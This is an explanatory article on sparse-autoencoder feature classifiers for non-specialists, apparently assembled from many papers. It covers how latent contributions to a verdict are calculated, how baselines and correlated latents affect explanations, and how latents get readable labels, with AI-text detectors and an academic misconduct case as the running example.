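# Showing Non-Specialists Which Features Drive a Sparse-Feature Classifier, and Checking That the Explanation Is True

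## What is a sparse-feature classifier, and who needs its decisions explained?

A sparse-feature classifier sorts inputs into categories by adding up a small number of learned features. The inputs are usually texts, and the categories might be "spam" and "not spam", or "written by a person" and "written by AI". The features normally come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of another, larger network as a long list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero for any one input. Because the classifier's score is a sum over latents, its operator can list the latents that moved the score most, describe each one briefly, and show the list to someone who has never trained a model, though a list that people find clear may still be inaccurate.

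People accused of cheating because of an AI-text detector have reason to want its decision explained. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay. His professor ran it through Turnitin, a commercial detection service, which gave it an AI score of 100%. Newby's parents ran it through two other detectors, and both returned 0%. The university upheld the accusation. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Judge Marber (2026) annulled the university's decision, partly because a later email from the professor had undermined his own report and partly because the process was unfair. The university had ignored the two contrary results, given Newby no chance to consult an adviser of his choice, and let the same official rule on the appeal. The judge did not decide which detector was right. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had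 spent six figures on legal costs.

The ruling gives all three detector results only as percentages, which leaves the two sides little to argue over except which detector to trust. If the results had included a list of reasons, Newby could have disputed the reasons and the professor could have judged whether they were any good, though the list would not have settled who wrote the essay.

### From neurons to latents

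A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its layers, turns every token into a list of numbers called raw activations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) studies a news classifier with 768 of these numbers per token. Showing readers all 768 would not help them, and showing only the largest would be little better, because a single position in the list (loosely, a neuron) tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call this polysemanticity. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives general readers the usual explanation, which is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so concepts have to share them. A high value at position 412 might go with legal language in one text and French place names in the next, so no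 single label would describe that position accurately.

An SAE tries to undo the sharing by giving the concepts more room. It has two halves. The encoder turns the raw activations of one token into latents, and the decoder tries to rebuild the raw activations from the latents alone:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of $d$ raw activations for the token, and $z$ is the list of $m$ latents, with $m$ usually several times larger than $d$. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of $m \times d$ learned weights, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of $m$ learned offsets. The function $\sigma$ is often the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A latent's value in $z$ is its activation on that token, and a latent at zero is silent. $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are the weights and offsets of the decoder,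 and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the pattern that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

Training adjusts all these weights, over a very large number of tokens, to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, summed over all $d$ positions. The second is the sum of the latents' absolute values, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the builder chooses. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the penalty on active latents, while a very large $\lambda$ drives every latent to zero, so the SAE rebuilds nothing. A common alternative drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each token, setting the others to zero. Kerrigan and colleagues do this with $k = 8$ and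 $m = 6{,}144$, so about 0.13% of the latents are active on any one token.

That formula contains no term for meaning. The hope is that a latent that rarely switches on will respond to one recognisable thing, and often it does. One latent in the news classifier, for example, responds to sports statistics. Others respond to several unrelated topics or show no clear pattern, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge. An SAE also may not be the only way to get usable units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in feed-forward blocks (the MLP neurons) are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. That weakens the blanket claim that neurons are unusable, but it does not by itself give each neuron a caption that a student could read. Sparsity means that few units matter, and those units may still be hard to describe.

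### From latents to a verdict

The SAE produces one list of latents per token, but the classifier needs one list per text, so builders pool the activations across tokens. With maximum pooling, the value for latent $i$ is its highest activation anywhere in the text, $h_i = \max_t z_{t,i}$, where $t$ runs over the tokens. With sum pooling, it is the total, $h_i = \sum_t z_{t,i}$. For example, if a latent has activations 0, 2, 0, 0.5 and 0 on a five-token sentence, the maximum is 2 and the sum is 2.5. If the text repeats that sentence ten times and the activations repeat too, the maximum is still 2 but the sum is 25. The sum therefore grows with the length of the text, while the maximum doesn't show whether the latent was active on one token or fifty. Both methods discard the token positions, so a display that highlights words has to recover them separately.

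Researchers differ in how they pool a feature's values across tokens. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) takes the maximum at each of four layers and joins the four resulting lists. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the sum, and its preferred version then converts that sum to 1 if it exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise. Other researchers skip pooling and use only the last token, on the theory that the network has gathered the earlier context by then.

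The last step is logistic regression, one of the oldest classifiers in statistics:

$$s = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i h_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Each $\beta_i$ is the learned weight of latent $i$, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The total $s$ is measured in log-odds, which the S-shaped curve on the right converts into a probability $p$. A total of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives about 88%, and −2 gives about 12%.

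An unrestricted logistic regression would give nearly every latent some weight, and the explanation of a verdict could run to thousands of lines. To prevent this, the builder chooses the weights to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j + \alpha \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

where $N$ is the number of training texts, $\ell_j$ is the penalty for a wrong or unconfident prediction on text $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the price of using weights at all. This is the L1 penalty. It charges the same price for every unit of weight, however small the weight already is, so a latent that improves the predictions by less than the price ends up at exactly zero. The other standard penalty, L2, squares the weights. Its charge fades away as a weight approaches zero, so weights shrink but hardly ever vanish. The elastic net adds the two together. It still produces zeros, and where two latents nearly duplicate each other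 it tends to share the weight between them, where a pure L1 penalty may pick one more or less arbitrarily.

Sparsity of the latents is different from sparsity of the weights. With eight active latents per token, an article of 100 tokens can activate as many as 800 different latents, and the L1 penalty on the weights has to reduce that number. Gallifant and colleagues used an L2 penalty, so their classifier takes latents as inputs but is not a sparse-feature classifier in the strict sense.

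### Two arrangements

People use latents to explain classification in two quite different ways, and most mistakes about these displays come from mixing them up.

One way is to build the classifier on the latents, as above. The weighted sum alone then determines the verdict, so if the display lists a latent with its weight and value, that latent contributed their product to the sum.

The other way is to analyse an existing neural classifier through latents. The network still classifies texts from its raw activations, and the SAE plays no part in the decision. Kerrigan and colleagues do this with their news classifier. Their tool, SAEfarer, shows for each latent how the network classified the texts on which that latent was active. The sports-statistics latent goes with correct "Sports" verdicts, which suggests that it contributes to them, but a latent can accompany a verdict without helping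 to cause it. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) train an SAE on a language model already fine-tuned to classify sentences. Alongside it, they train a small classifier to copy the model's decisions using only a subset of the latents. Even if this classifier copies the decisions very well, it may not reach them the way the model does.

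The arrangements can also be combined. In one version of their detector, Dugan and colleagues fine-tune a network to recognise AI text, train SAEs on that network, and then build a new classifier on the latents. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, the fine-tuned network caught 77.9% of the AI texts in one unfamiliar test set and the new classifier caught 63.5%. The two must therefore disagree about some texts, and a true explanation of the new classifier's decisions on those texts cannot also be true of the network's. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note more generally that a classifier built on latents can be useful without establishing what the original model computes.

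### Accuracy, and why legibility carries the case

The evidence doesn't show that these classifiers are more accurate than the alternatives, so their builders can't justify them by accuracy and treat the explanations as a bonus. The natural alternative is an ordinary probe, a simple classifier (often also logistic regression) that takes the raw activations as inputs, without an SAE.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets, from grammaticality to whether a named athlete plays basketball. To measure what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the existing toolkit, they chose the best method for each dataset on validation data, then tested it on fresh data. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered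 average test performance. Results were similar with scarce data, imbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. A latent for the phrase "living room" detected it nearly perfectly in English but did not activate on the French translation.

Gallifant and colleagues reported the opposite on tasks such as detecting toxic text and harmful prompts. Their classifiers beat both a word-count method and a probe on raw activations, but the latents came from every token in the text and the raw activations from only the last one. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, the figure rose to 19.6% when they pooled the latents over all tokens, then fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes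 a decent way of pooling. The difference in pooling probably explains a good part of the disagreement, but Lamsiyah and colleagues rightly caution that nobody has matched the models, data and classifiers across the two papers, so it may not explain all of it.

There is also a reason to expect no gain. The latents are computed from the raw activations and reconstruct them imperfectly, so some information is lost before classification, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*.

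The best recent result in favour comes from Dugan and colleagues. On another unfamiliar test set, one of their SAE classifiers had an F1 score of 92.2, against 75.2 for a fine-tuned network. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.) However, the comparison does not include an ordinary probe on the same raw activations, and the SAE classifier used a network that had not been fine-tuned for detection. The gain may therefore come mostly from not fine-tuning the network, rather than from the SAE. Dugan and colleagues say the primary benefit of such classifiers is interpretability rather than accuracy.

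So the case for a sparse-feature classifier rests on people being able to understand its features. An ordinary probe is also a weighted sum, and its operator could print an equally exact list of what contributed to a verdict, but an entry such as "position 412 added 0.3" would be accurate and still useless to a reader. In an example from Kantamneni and colleagues, a single latent separated human from ChatGPT text rather well in one dataset, and it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An instructor with no training in machine learning can see that this is a bad reason to accuse someone of using ChatGPT.

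They then found the same flaw with an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most. Probes and latents therefore differ in legibility only by degree and convenience. Latents do, however, split the classifier's decision into parts that a person can accept or reject one at a time, whereas a probe gives one blended pattern to interpret. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful when nobody can name the relevant concept in advance, and someone asking why a detector flagged an essay is in exactly that position.

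### Who is asking

A non-specialist here means anyone without training in machine learning who must use, judge or contest a classifier's decision. These people do not all want the same thing from an explanation.

A person judged by a classifier wants to know what in the text produced the verdict and whether they can challenge it. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, treats something close to this as a matter of fair procedure. In its *Casework note* on AI and academic misconduct, the OIA tells universities to inform accused students in writing what they may have done wrong and why the university thinks so, and to give them all the relevant evidence, including reports from detection software. The burden of proof stays with the university. A general account of how the detector works is of little use to an accused student, who needs an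 explanation that points to sentences they wrote.

An instructor or misconduct panel has to decide how much weight to give the detector's verdict alongside the other evidence. The OIA expects decision-makers to understand the software's strengths and limitations and to give clear reasons for their findings. Turnitin's spokeswoman described the product to Newsday as "one, but not the only, tool", and Newby's professor had cited other grounds, including that the essay did not sound like a college student. Decision-makers need to see whether the detector's reasons are independent of their own suspicions or merely repeat them, and how much of the score the displayed reasons do not account for.

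Auditors, such as compliance officers, ombudsmen and regulators, need to know whether the classifier gives weight to something it shouldn't across many cases, and whom that harms. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a student who looked up synonyms on Google because they were writing in a second language. When the student explained this to a misconduct panel, the panel took it as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The OIA upheld part of the complaint and found, among other things, that the university had not considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. An auditor could not answer that question from an explanation of a single essay, and would need the full set of weights and a count of how often each heavily weighted latent is active in the writing of different groups.

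Existing tools tend to offer this wider view and to be designed for experts. SAEfarer ranks latents by the classifier's verdicts and errors over a whole dataset. The five people who tried it in the pilot evaluation were doctoral students in machine-learning interpretability or explainability who already knew what an SAE was. Most of them asked for a view of every latent active on a single text, which SAEfarer did not offer and which an accused student would need to start from.

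## How is each latent's influence on a prediction calculated?

For a linear classifier, the calculation is one multiplication per latent, because each latent appears in exactly one term of the weighted sum $s$. If someone sets latent $j$ to zero and leaves everything else alone, that term disappears and the score becomes $s - \beta_j h_j$. The product

$$c_j = \beta_j h_j$$

is therefore both the latent's share of the sum and the exact effect of switching it off, an operation known as zero-ablation. This holds however closely the latents are related, because none of the other terms contains $h_j$. Dugan and colleagues explain their detector's verdicts in this way, by listing the latents with the largest contributions.

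A latent's weight alone is a poor measure of its influence, because the weight depends on the scale of the activations. If a latent's activations were all ten times larger, a weight one tenth the size would give the same predictions. Raw SAE activations differ in scale by several orders of magnitude, and an L1 penalty would favour latents with large values, since they can have the same effect with smaller weights. Dugan and colleagues therefore divide each latent by its root-mean-square over the training texts before fitting. They don't subtract the mean, so an inactive latent stays at zero and doesn't appear in the explanation. They also set the penalty so that a typical document has 30 to 100 active latents with non-zero weights, few enough for a person to read through.

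### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, but the latents resemble ones that Dugan and colleagues found in their detectors of AI-written peer reviews. The detector has an intercept of −0.4. In one review it picks up requests for clarification (+1.2), the word "thorough" (+0.8), a bold heading with a colon (+0.6) and a sentence opening with "I" (−0.9). All the other latents together add +0.2, which is the remainder if a display shows only the four. The total is

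$$-0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 - 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.5$$

and the S-shaped curve turns 1.5 into a probability of 82% that an AI wrote the review.

Real decisions can depend on many small contributions or mostly on one large one. Dugan and colleagues show a review by GPT-4o that also scored 82%. The contributions towards AI add up to 2.22, but the largest is only 0.27, and 15 latents below the top seven together contribute 0.88, about 40% of the AI total. In another of their examples, a medical text by Llama 3 that scored 89%, a single latent contributes 2.10 of the 3.10 towards AI. Without it, the probability would be about 51%.

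### Measuring from an average text

Zero is only one possible baseline. The usual alternative compares the text with an average one:

$$\phi_j = \beta_j (h_j - \mu_j)$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the mean activation of latent $j$ over a reference set of texts. These contributions add up to this text's score minus the average score in the reference set.

SHAP, a popular method for explaining individual predictions, gives the same result for a linear classifier. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player receives the amount the winnings rise when they join the team, averaged over every possible order of joining. Here the players are the latents and the winnings are the score. Until a latent joins, the calculation uses an expected value in place of its actual activation.

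Let $S$ be the set of latents that have already joined. If the latents are statistically independent, knowing those in $S$ tells us nothing about the rest, so the rest sit at their means:

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i h_i + \sum_{i \notin S} \beta_i \mu_i$$

When latent $j$ joins, only its own term changes, from $\beta_j \mu_j$ to $\beta_j h_j$:

$$v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) = \beta_j (h_j - \mu_j)$$

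The right-hand side doesn't depend on $S$, so the latent adds the same amount whatever order the latents join in. Its average over all orders is therefore that amount. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives this proof in full.

Latents are rarely independent, but Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the formula still holds if the calculation treats them as independent. They call this the interventional version. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes it, for a linear model, as the change in the score when one feature returns to its average value.

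Applied to the invented review, the two baselines give different lists:

| Latent | Weight | Activation | Mean | Contribution from zero | Contribution from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for clarification | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 | +1.2 | +0.70 |
| The word "thorough" | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.64 |
| Bold heading with colon | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.45 |
| Sentence opening with "I" | −0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0 |

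If the remaining latents also add +0.2 in an average review, the average score is −0.29, and the four contributions raise it to the same 1.5. The "I" latent no longer appears in the list because its value in this review is exactly average, so a reviewer accused of using AI would not see the strongest evidence in their favor.

A latent can also contribute to the prediction when it is inactive. Measured from the average, a review with no sentence opening with "I" gets −0.9 × (0 − 1.0) = +0.9 towards AI. That is a fair account of how the review differs from others, but there are no words in it to highlight. The contribution also depends on which reviews are used as the reference set. If the "I" latent averages 1.5 in reviews written by people, then measured against those alone, the original review gets −0.9 × (1.0 − 1.5) = +0.45 from this latent. The same sentence can therefore count towards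 a human author, towards AI or not at all, depending on the reference, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

None of these numbers is wrong. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that changing the baseline changes the question being answered, and that an "important" variable may simply be the one furthest from the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes choosing a baseline as deciding what counts as a feature's absence, and warns that zero is often a bad choice. In an image, for example, zero means black, and black pixels can be part of the picture. That objection is weaker for latents, because zero means the latent is inactive. The average is arguably a stranger baseline here. A mean of 0.2 for "thorough" might come from an activation of 1.0 in one review in five and zero in the rest, in which case no review has the average activation.

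*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains credit refusals by comparing the refused applicant with one who passes. An explanation of a detector's result could also compare a flagged text with one that the detector clears.

For someone contesting a verdict, zero seems the best default baseline, since the list then contains only things the detector picked up in their text. The average is a better baseline for a reader who wants to know what is unusual about the text. The display has to show which baseline it uses. The choice does not affect comparisons between two texts, because the two formulas differ by $\beta_j \mu_j$, which is the same for every text. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves a similar result for naive Bayes, another simple classifier.

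### Log-odds and percentage points

All these contributions are in log-odds, which few non-specialists use. There is no fixed rate for converting log-odds into percentage points.

Removing the clarification latent from the invented review lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.3 and the probability from 82% to 57%, a drop of 24 points when calculated from the unrounded probabilities. In a review scored at 98%, or about 3.89 log-odds, the same removal lowers the log-odds to 2.69, or almost 94%. The latent contributes 1.2 to the score in both reviews, but the probability falls by only about 4 points in the second because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is nearly flat there.

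This can reverse which of two latents appears more important. In the GPT-4o review from Dugan and colleagues, the top latent contributes 0.27, and removing it would lower the probability by about 4 percentage points. In a human-written review that their detector scored at 2%, a latent for first-person pronouns has a contribution larger in magnitude, −0.36, but removing it would raise the probability by less than a percentage point.

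Effects measured in percentage points also can't be added together. In the invented review, removing "thorough" alone lowers the probability by 15 points and removing the clarification latent alone lowers it by 24, a total of 39, but removing both lowers it by 44. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a triage note with two redundant warning signs. Removing one sign cuts the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 98.9% to 94.3%, so an explanation in probabilities makes the sign look trivial.

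Aas and colleagues also think it more natural to add contributions in log-odds, since sums of probability contributions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but they concede that log-odds contributions are hard to interpret. A workable compromise is to add the contributions in log-odds and give percentages only for whole scores, such as "82% with this latent, 57% without it".

The average score of −0.29 in the example corresponds to a probability of 43%, but that may not be the average of the individual probabilities. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* illustrates this with a set of cases where half have log-odds of 0 and half have log-odds of 4. The average log-odds is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, but the average probability is 74%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

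### One decision or a whole dataset

The lists so far rank latents for one text. An auditor would rank them over a whole dataset, which requires some kind of average. Dugan and colleagues use the mean change in the score under zero-ablation. The latent for requests for more information or clarification ranks highest for GPT-4o reviews, at about +1.0, and the latent for a first-person "I" at the start of a sentence is the strongest sign of a human author, at about −0.9.

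The dataset ranking and a single review's ranking can disagree without either being wrong. A latent's mean zero-ablation effect over all reviews is $\beta_j \mu_j$. In the invented example, these effects are −0.9 for "I", +0.5 for clarification, +0.16 for "thorough" and +0.15 for the heading. The "I" latent ranks first across the dataset but is absent from this review's list when the average is the baseline. The "thorough" latent has a small mean effect because it is rare, but it has a considerable effect on the prediction for a review that uses the word.

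Averaging goes wrong when the baseline is itself an average. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) calculates exact SHAP values for all 32,768 latents of a logistic classifier, then ranks the latents by their mean signed value over 2,000 held-out texts. For a linear score, that mean equals

$$\beta_j (\bar{h}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\bar{h}_j$ is the latent's mean in the 2,000 texts and $\mu_j$ is its mean in the 100 training texts that serve as the baseline. If both samples come from the same population, the expected value is zero for every latent, and the ranking will largely reflect the luck of the draw. A latent active in 1% of texts, for instance, has a 37% chance of being silent in all 100. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, avoid the cancellation by averaging absolute values,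 at the price of losing the direction. Averaging separately over AI and human texts would keep it.

A simpler dataset ranking orders features by the size of their weights, once the features are on a common scale. Whether this ranking can be trusted depends on how sparse the classifier is. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested this on a sentiment classifier, using the network's own features rather than SAE latents. With an ordinary dense final layer, accuracy was 91.5%. The five features with the largest weights reached 53.1% on their own, close to guessing, while the remaining features reached 91.3% without them, so a list of the five largest weights would have been almost irrelevant to the classifier's decisions. With a sparse layer, the top five features alone kept the full accuracy of 90.4%, while the remaining features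 reached 50.9%.

### Rankings by association

Some tools rank latents by the company they keep, without measuring any contribution. Kerrigan and colleagues do this in SAEfarer, where no classifier weights the latents and so there is no $\beta_j$ to multiply. (Gradients through the network are another option, with problems of their own.)

SAEfarer counts a text as activating a latent if at least one token does. The user picks a predicted label $a$ and a true label $b$, and the tool ranks each latent $j$ by

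$$r_j = \frac{\text{texts that activate } j \text{, with prediction } a \text{ and true label } b}{\text{texts that activate } j}$$

Choosing "Business" as the prediction and "Sci/Tech" as the truth shows latents that accompany that mistake. Either label can also be "Any", which accepts every class, or "Different", which accepts every class except the one chosen for the other label. A prediction of "Sports" with a truth of "Any" gives the share of texts classified as Sports, and "Any" with "Different" gives the error rate.

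The ranking is purely correlational and, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't account for how strongly a latent is active. The formula also doesn't account for how many texts a latent is active in. A latent active in only three texts, all about sport, scores 100% and outranks one active in 1,000 texts, 980 of which are about sport.

A latent can be almost perfectly associated with AI text and still contribute nothing to the prediction, because the classifier gives it a weight of zero and relies on a near-duplicate instead. A latent can also contribute to the prediction without being associated with the answer. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two features, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is unrelated noise. The best classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$, which removes the noise exactly.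 The weight of $x_2$ is −1, equal in size to that of $x_1$, even though $x_2$ has no association with the answer. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

If $x_2$ were a latent for long sentences, a display of contributions would correctly show it pulling the score towards "human". A reader would probably conclude that people write longer sentences than AI does, though nothing in the data would support that. Contributions are the right way to explain the classifier's verdict, but they are weak evidence about how AI text differs from human text.

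### When latents overlap

Near-duplicate latents cause trouble for every list of this kind. Suppose two latents always have identical activations and the classifier needs a combined weight of 0.8 on them. It can put $a$ on one and $0.8 - a$ on the other, and the predictions are the same for any $a$. For any split between 0 and 0.8, the L1 penalty is the same too:

$$|a| + |0.8 - a| = 0.8$$

When latents are identical, the training objective doesn't determine which of them get weight. Real latents are only nearly identical, so small quirks in the data determine which ones the L1 penalty keeps. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) aims to correct this instability. The explanation might list "the word thorough" after one training run and "words of praise for a paper" after the next, even though the verdicts hardly change.

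The elastic net breaks the tie by choosing equal shares, which minimize its squared term, $a^2 + (0.8 - a)^2$. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) points out a drawback: the model is denser and keeps redundant variables. Equal splitting can also make a top-k display misleading. In the invented review, "thorough" contributes +0.8 and is the third-largest entry. Split evenly between two duplicates, it becomes two entries of +0.4, both smaller than the bold heading's +0.6. A display of the top three would then omit the word, although its total contribution is still +0.8.

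Aas and colleagues suggest grouping dependent features and showing the sum for each group. This works well for duplicate latents, since the sum stays at +0.8 however the weight is divided between them. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) instead fits the classifier repeatedly, with 16 to 256 candidate latents, and ranks each latent by its median position across the fits.

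Neither remedy deals with instability in the SAE itself. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs from different random starts and found that many individual latents rarely reappear, although the unstable latents as a group cover much the same directions in the network's activity each time. After retraining the SAE, an operator may therefore have to explain the same verdict with a different list of latents.

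Another response is to share credit through the explanation. Chen and colleagues call this the observational version of the Shapley value. It replaces an unknown latent with the value one would expect given the known latents, instead of its plain mean. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) shows the effect on the simplest possible score, $x_1 + x_2$, where both features have mean zero and correlation $\rho$. Working through the orders of joining gives

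$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1 - x_2)$$

and the mirror image for $\phi_2$. With $\rho = 0.8$, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the contributions are 1.4 and −0.4. The second feature is exactly average and adds nothing to the score, yet it receives −0.4.

Credit can even go to something the classifier never sees. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years without giving it body mass index, and the observational version still assigned importance to body mass index because it correlates with the model's inputs. An auditor looking for hidden proxies might want that, but it gives an accused person a false account of the detector.

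Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the interventional version for explaining a particular model and the observational version for learning about the world. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the observational version recovered more of the true genes from an L1 model than the interventional version did. Fitting an elastic net and using the interventional version worked about as well and took seconds, while estimating the observational values took six hours. However, sharing credit doesn't identify redundant features. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) describe a chain of three features in which only the last directly drives the outcome. The features' Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so the first two get credit even though they add no information once the third is known.

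### Several classes, and classifiers that are not linear

A classifier with several classes has a separate score for each class and a separate weight for each pair of latent and class. Each latent then has one contribution per class, as Lin and Fukuyama explain, and a single bar can't represent it. With the usual rule for turning the scores into probabilities, only the differences between scores matter. A latent that adds 2 to both "Sports" and "Business" does nothing to decide between them, though a list of reasons for "Sports" would put it near the top. To explain why a text came out as $a$ rather than $b$, the number to show is

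$$(\beta_{j,a} - \beta_{j,b})\,h_j$$

which is again a single contribution in log-odds, this time for one class against the other.

The simple formula fails for a non-linear classifier, because the effect of a latent then depends on the others. For example, a score might rise by 1 when either or both of two latents are active. When both are active, switching off just one changes nothing, so zero-ablation gives each a contribution of 0. The Shapley value gives each 0.5, which adds up to the full increase of 1. Here the averaging over orders affects the result, and it takes a lot of computation because 100 latents have about $10^{30}$ possible subsets. An efficient algorithm exists for classifiers made of decision trees, but neural classifiers generally need approximations.

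To check whether their detectors lose much by being linear, Dugan and colleagues trained XGBoost, a tree-based method that can use interactions between latents, on the same inputs. It generally did no better than logistic regression, so the latents' effects seem to be mostly additive. The exception was the version built on the network they had fine-tuned for detection, where XGBoost recovered most of the accuracy that the linear classifier had lost. But with XGBoost, each latent's influence can no longer be calculated with one multiplication.

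## How does a numbered latent get a name or picture that people can read?

A classifier identifies each latent only by a number. In the AI-text detectors that Dugan and colleagues built, 13_15950 means latent 15,950 in the SAE at layer 13, and training gives it a weight but no meaning. To find a meaning, someone has to run many texts or images through the network, record where the latent is active, and work out what those places have in common. Nearly all the methods below start from that record and differ mainly in how much they leave the reader to work out.

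### Snippets, word clouds and pictures

The simplest method is to show the reader a few short passages in which the latent is active, with the active words highlighted. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that released a labelling toolkit in 2024, gives an example with "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" highlighted in three sentences. Most English speakers will recognise these as idioms without needing a label.

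The passages that activate a latent most strongly usually look more alike than the rest. EleutherAI found that labels written from only these passages were too narrow and fitted the weaker activations badly, and that examples from the whole range of activation strengths gave better labels. A person who reads the passages directly would presumably also understand the latent better by seeing the whole range.

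A word cloud drops the passages and shows only the words on which the latent is active, drawing each word larger the more often or more strongly the latent is active on it. This works for a latent that responds to "thorough" wherever it appears. It works badly for a latent that responds to full stops, because the cloud would show only a dot, and for one that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", because the cloud would show a large "stop" without the condition.

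Word intrusion is a test for displays of this kind in which people see a set of words and pick the one that doesn't belong. Chang and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for topic models, which sort documents by the words they share. Paulo and Belrose (2026) adapted it to latents in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They show whole passages instead of single words because many latents are active on several words in a row.

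For images, a display can highlight patches the way it highlights snippets of text. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) train SAEs on the patches into which a vision network cuts each picture, so every patch has its own activations and a display can lay them over the photograph. A single latent may cover only part of what a person would call one thing. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) note that an SAE may split a bird's striped belly into one latent for stripes and another for the belly region. They therefore match each human-annotated concept to a small group of latents, which consistently worked better than matching it to one.

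A program can also synthesise a picture by starting from noise and changing the pixels until the latent is as active as possible. The result contains no accidental background, but it often looks like nothing a person has seen. Paulo and Belrose cite a 2020 experiment by Borowski and colleagues, in which people had to tell which of two images strongly activated a unit in a vision network. Natural images explained the unit better than synthesised ones, so photographs seem the safer choice for a general audience.

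Klotz and colleagues also use generated images, but to check a name that a latent already has. They made pairs of pictures that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a plain belly and a striped one. A group of latents matched to "striped belly" should be off for the plain belly and on for the striped one. If it doesn't switch on, the match was probably due to something else that birds with striped bellies have in common.

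### Labels written by a language model

A display of ten latents with five snippets each would give a misconduct panel 50 passages to read, none of them from the essay in dispute. A label of a few words is much easier to use, and most current tools use a language model to write the labels. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace this approach to a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. In 2024 EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million latents at about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

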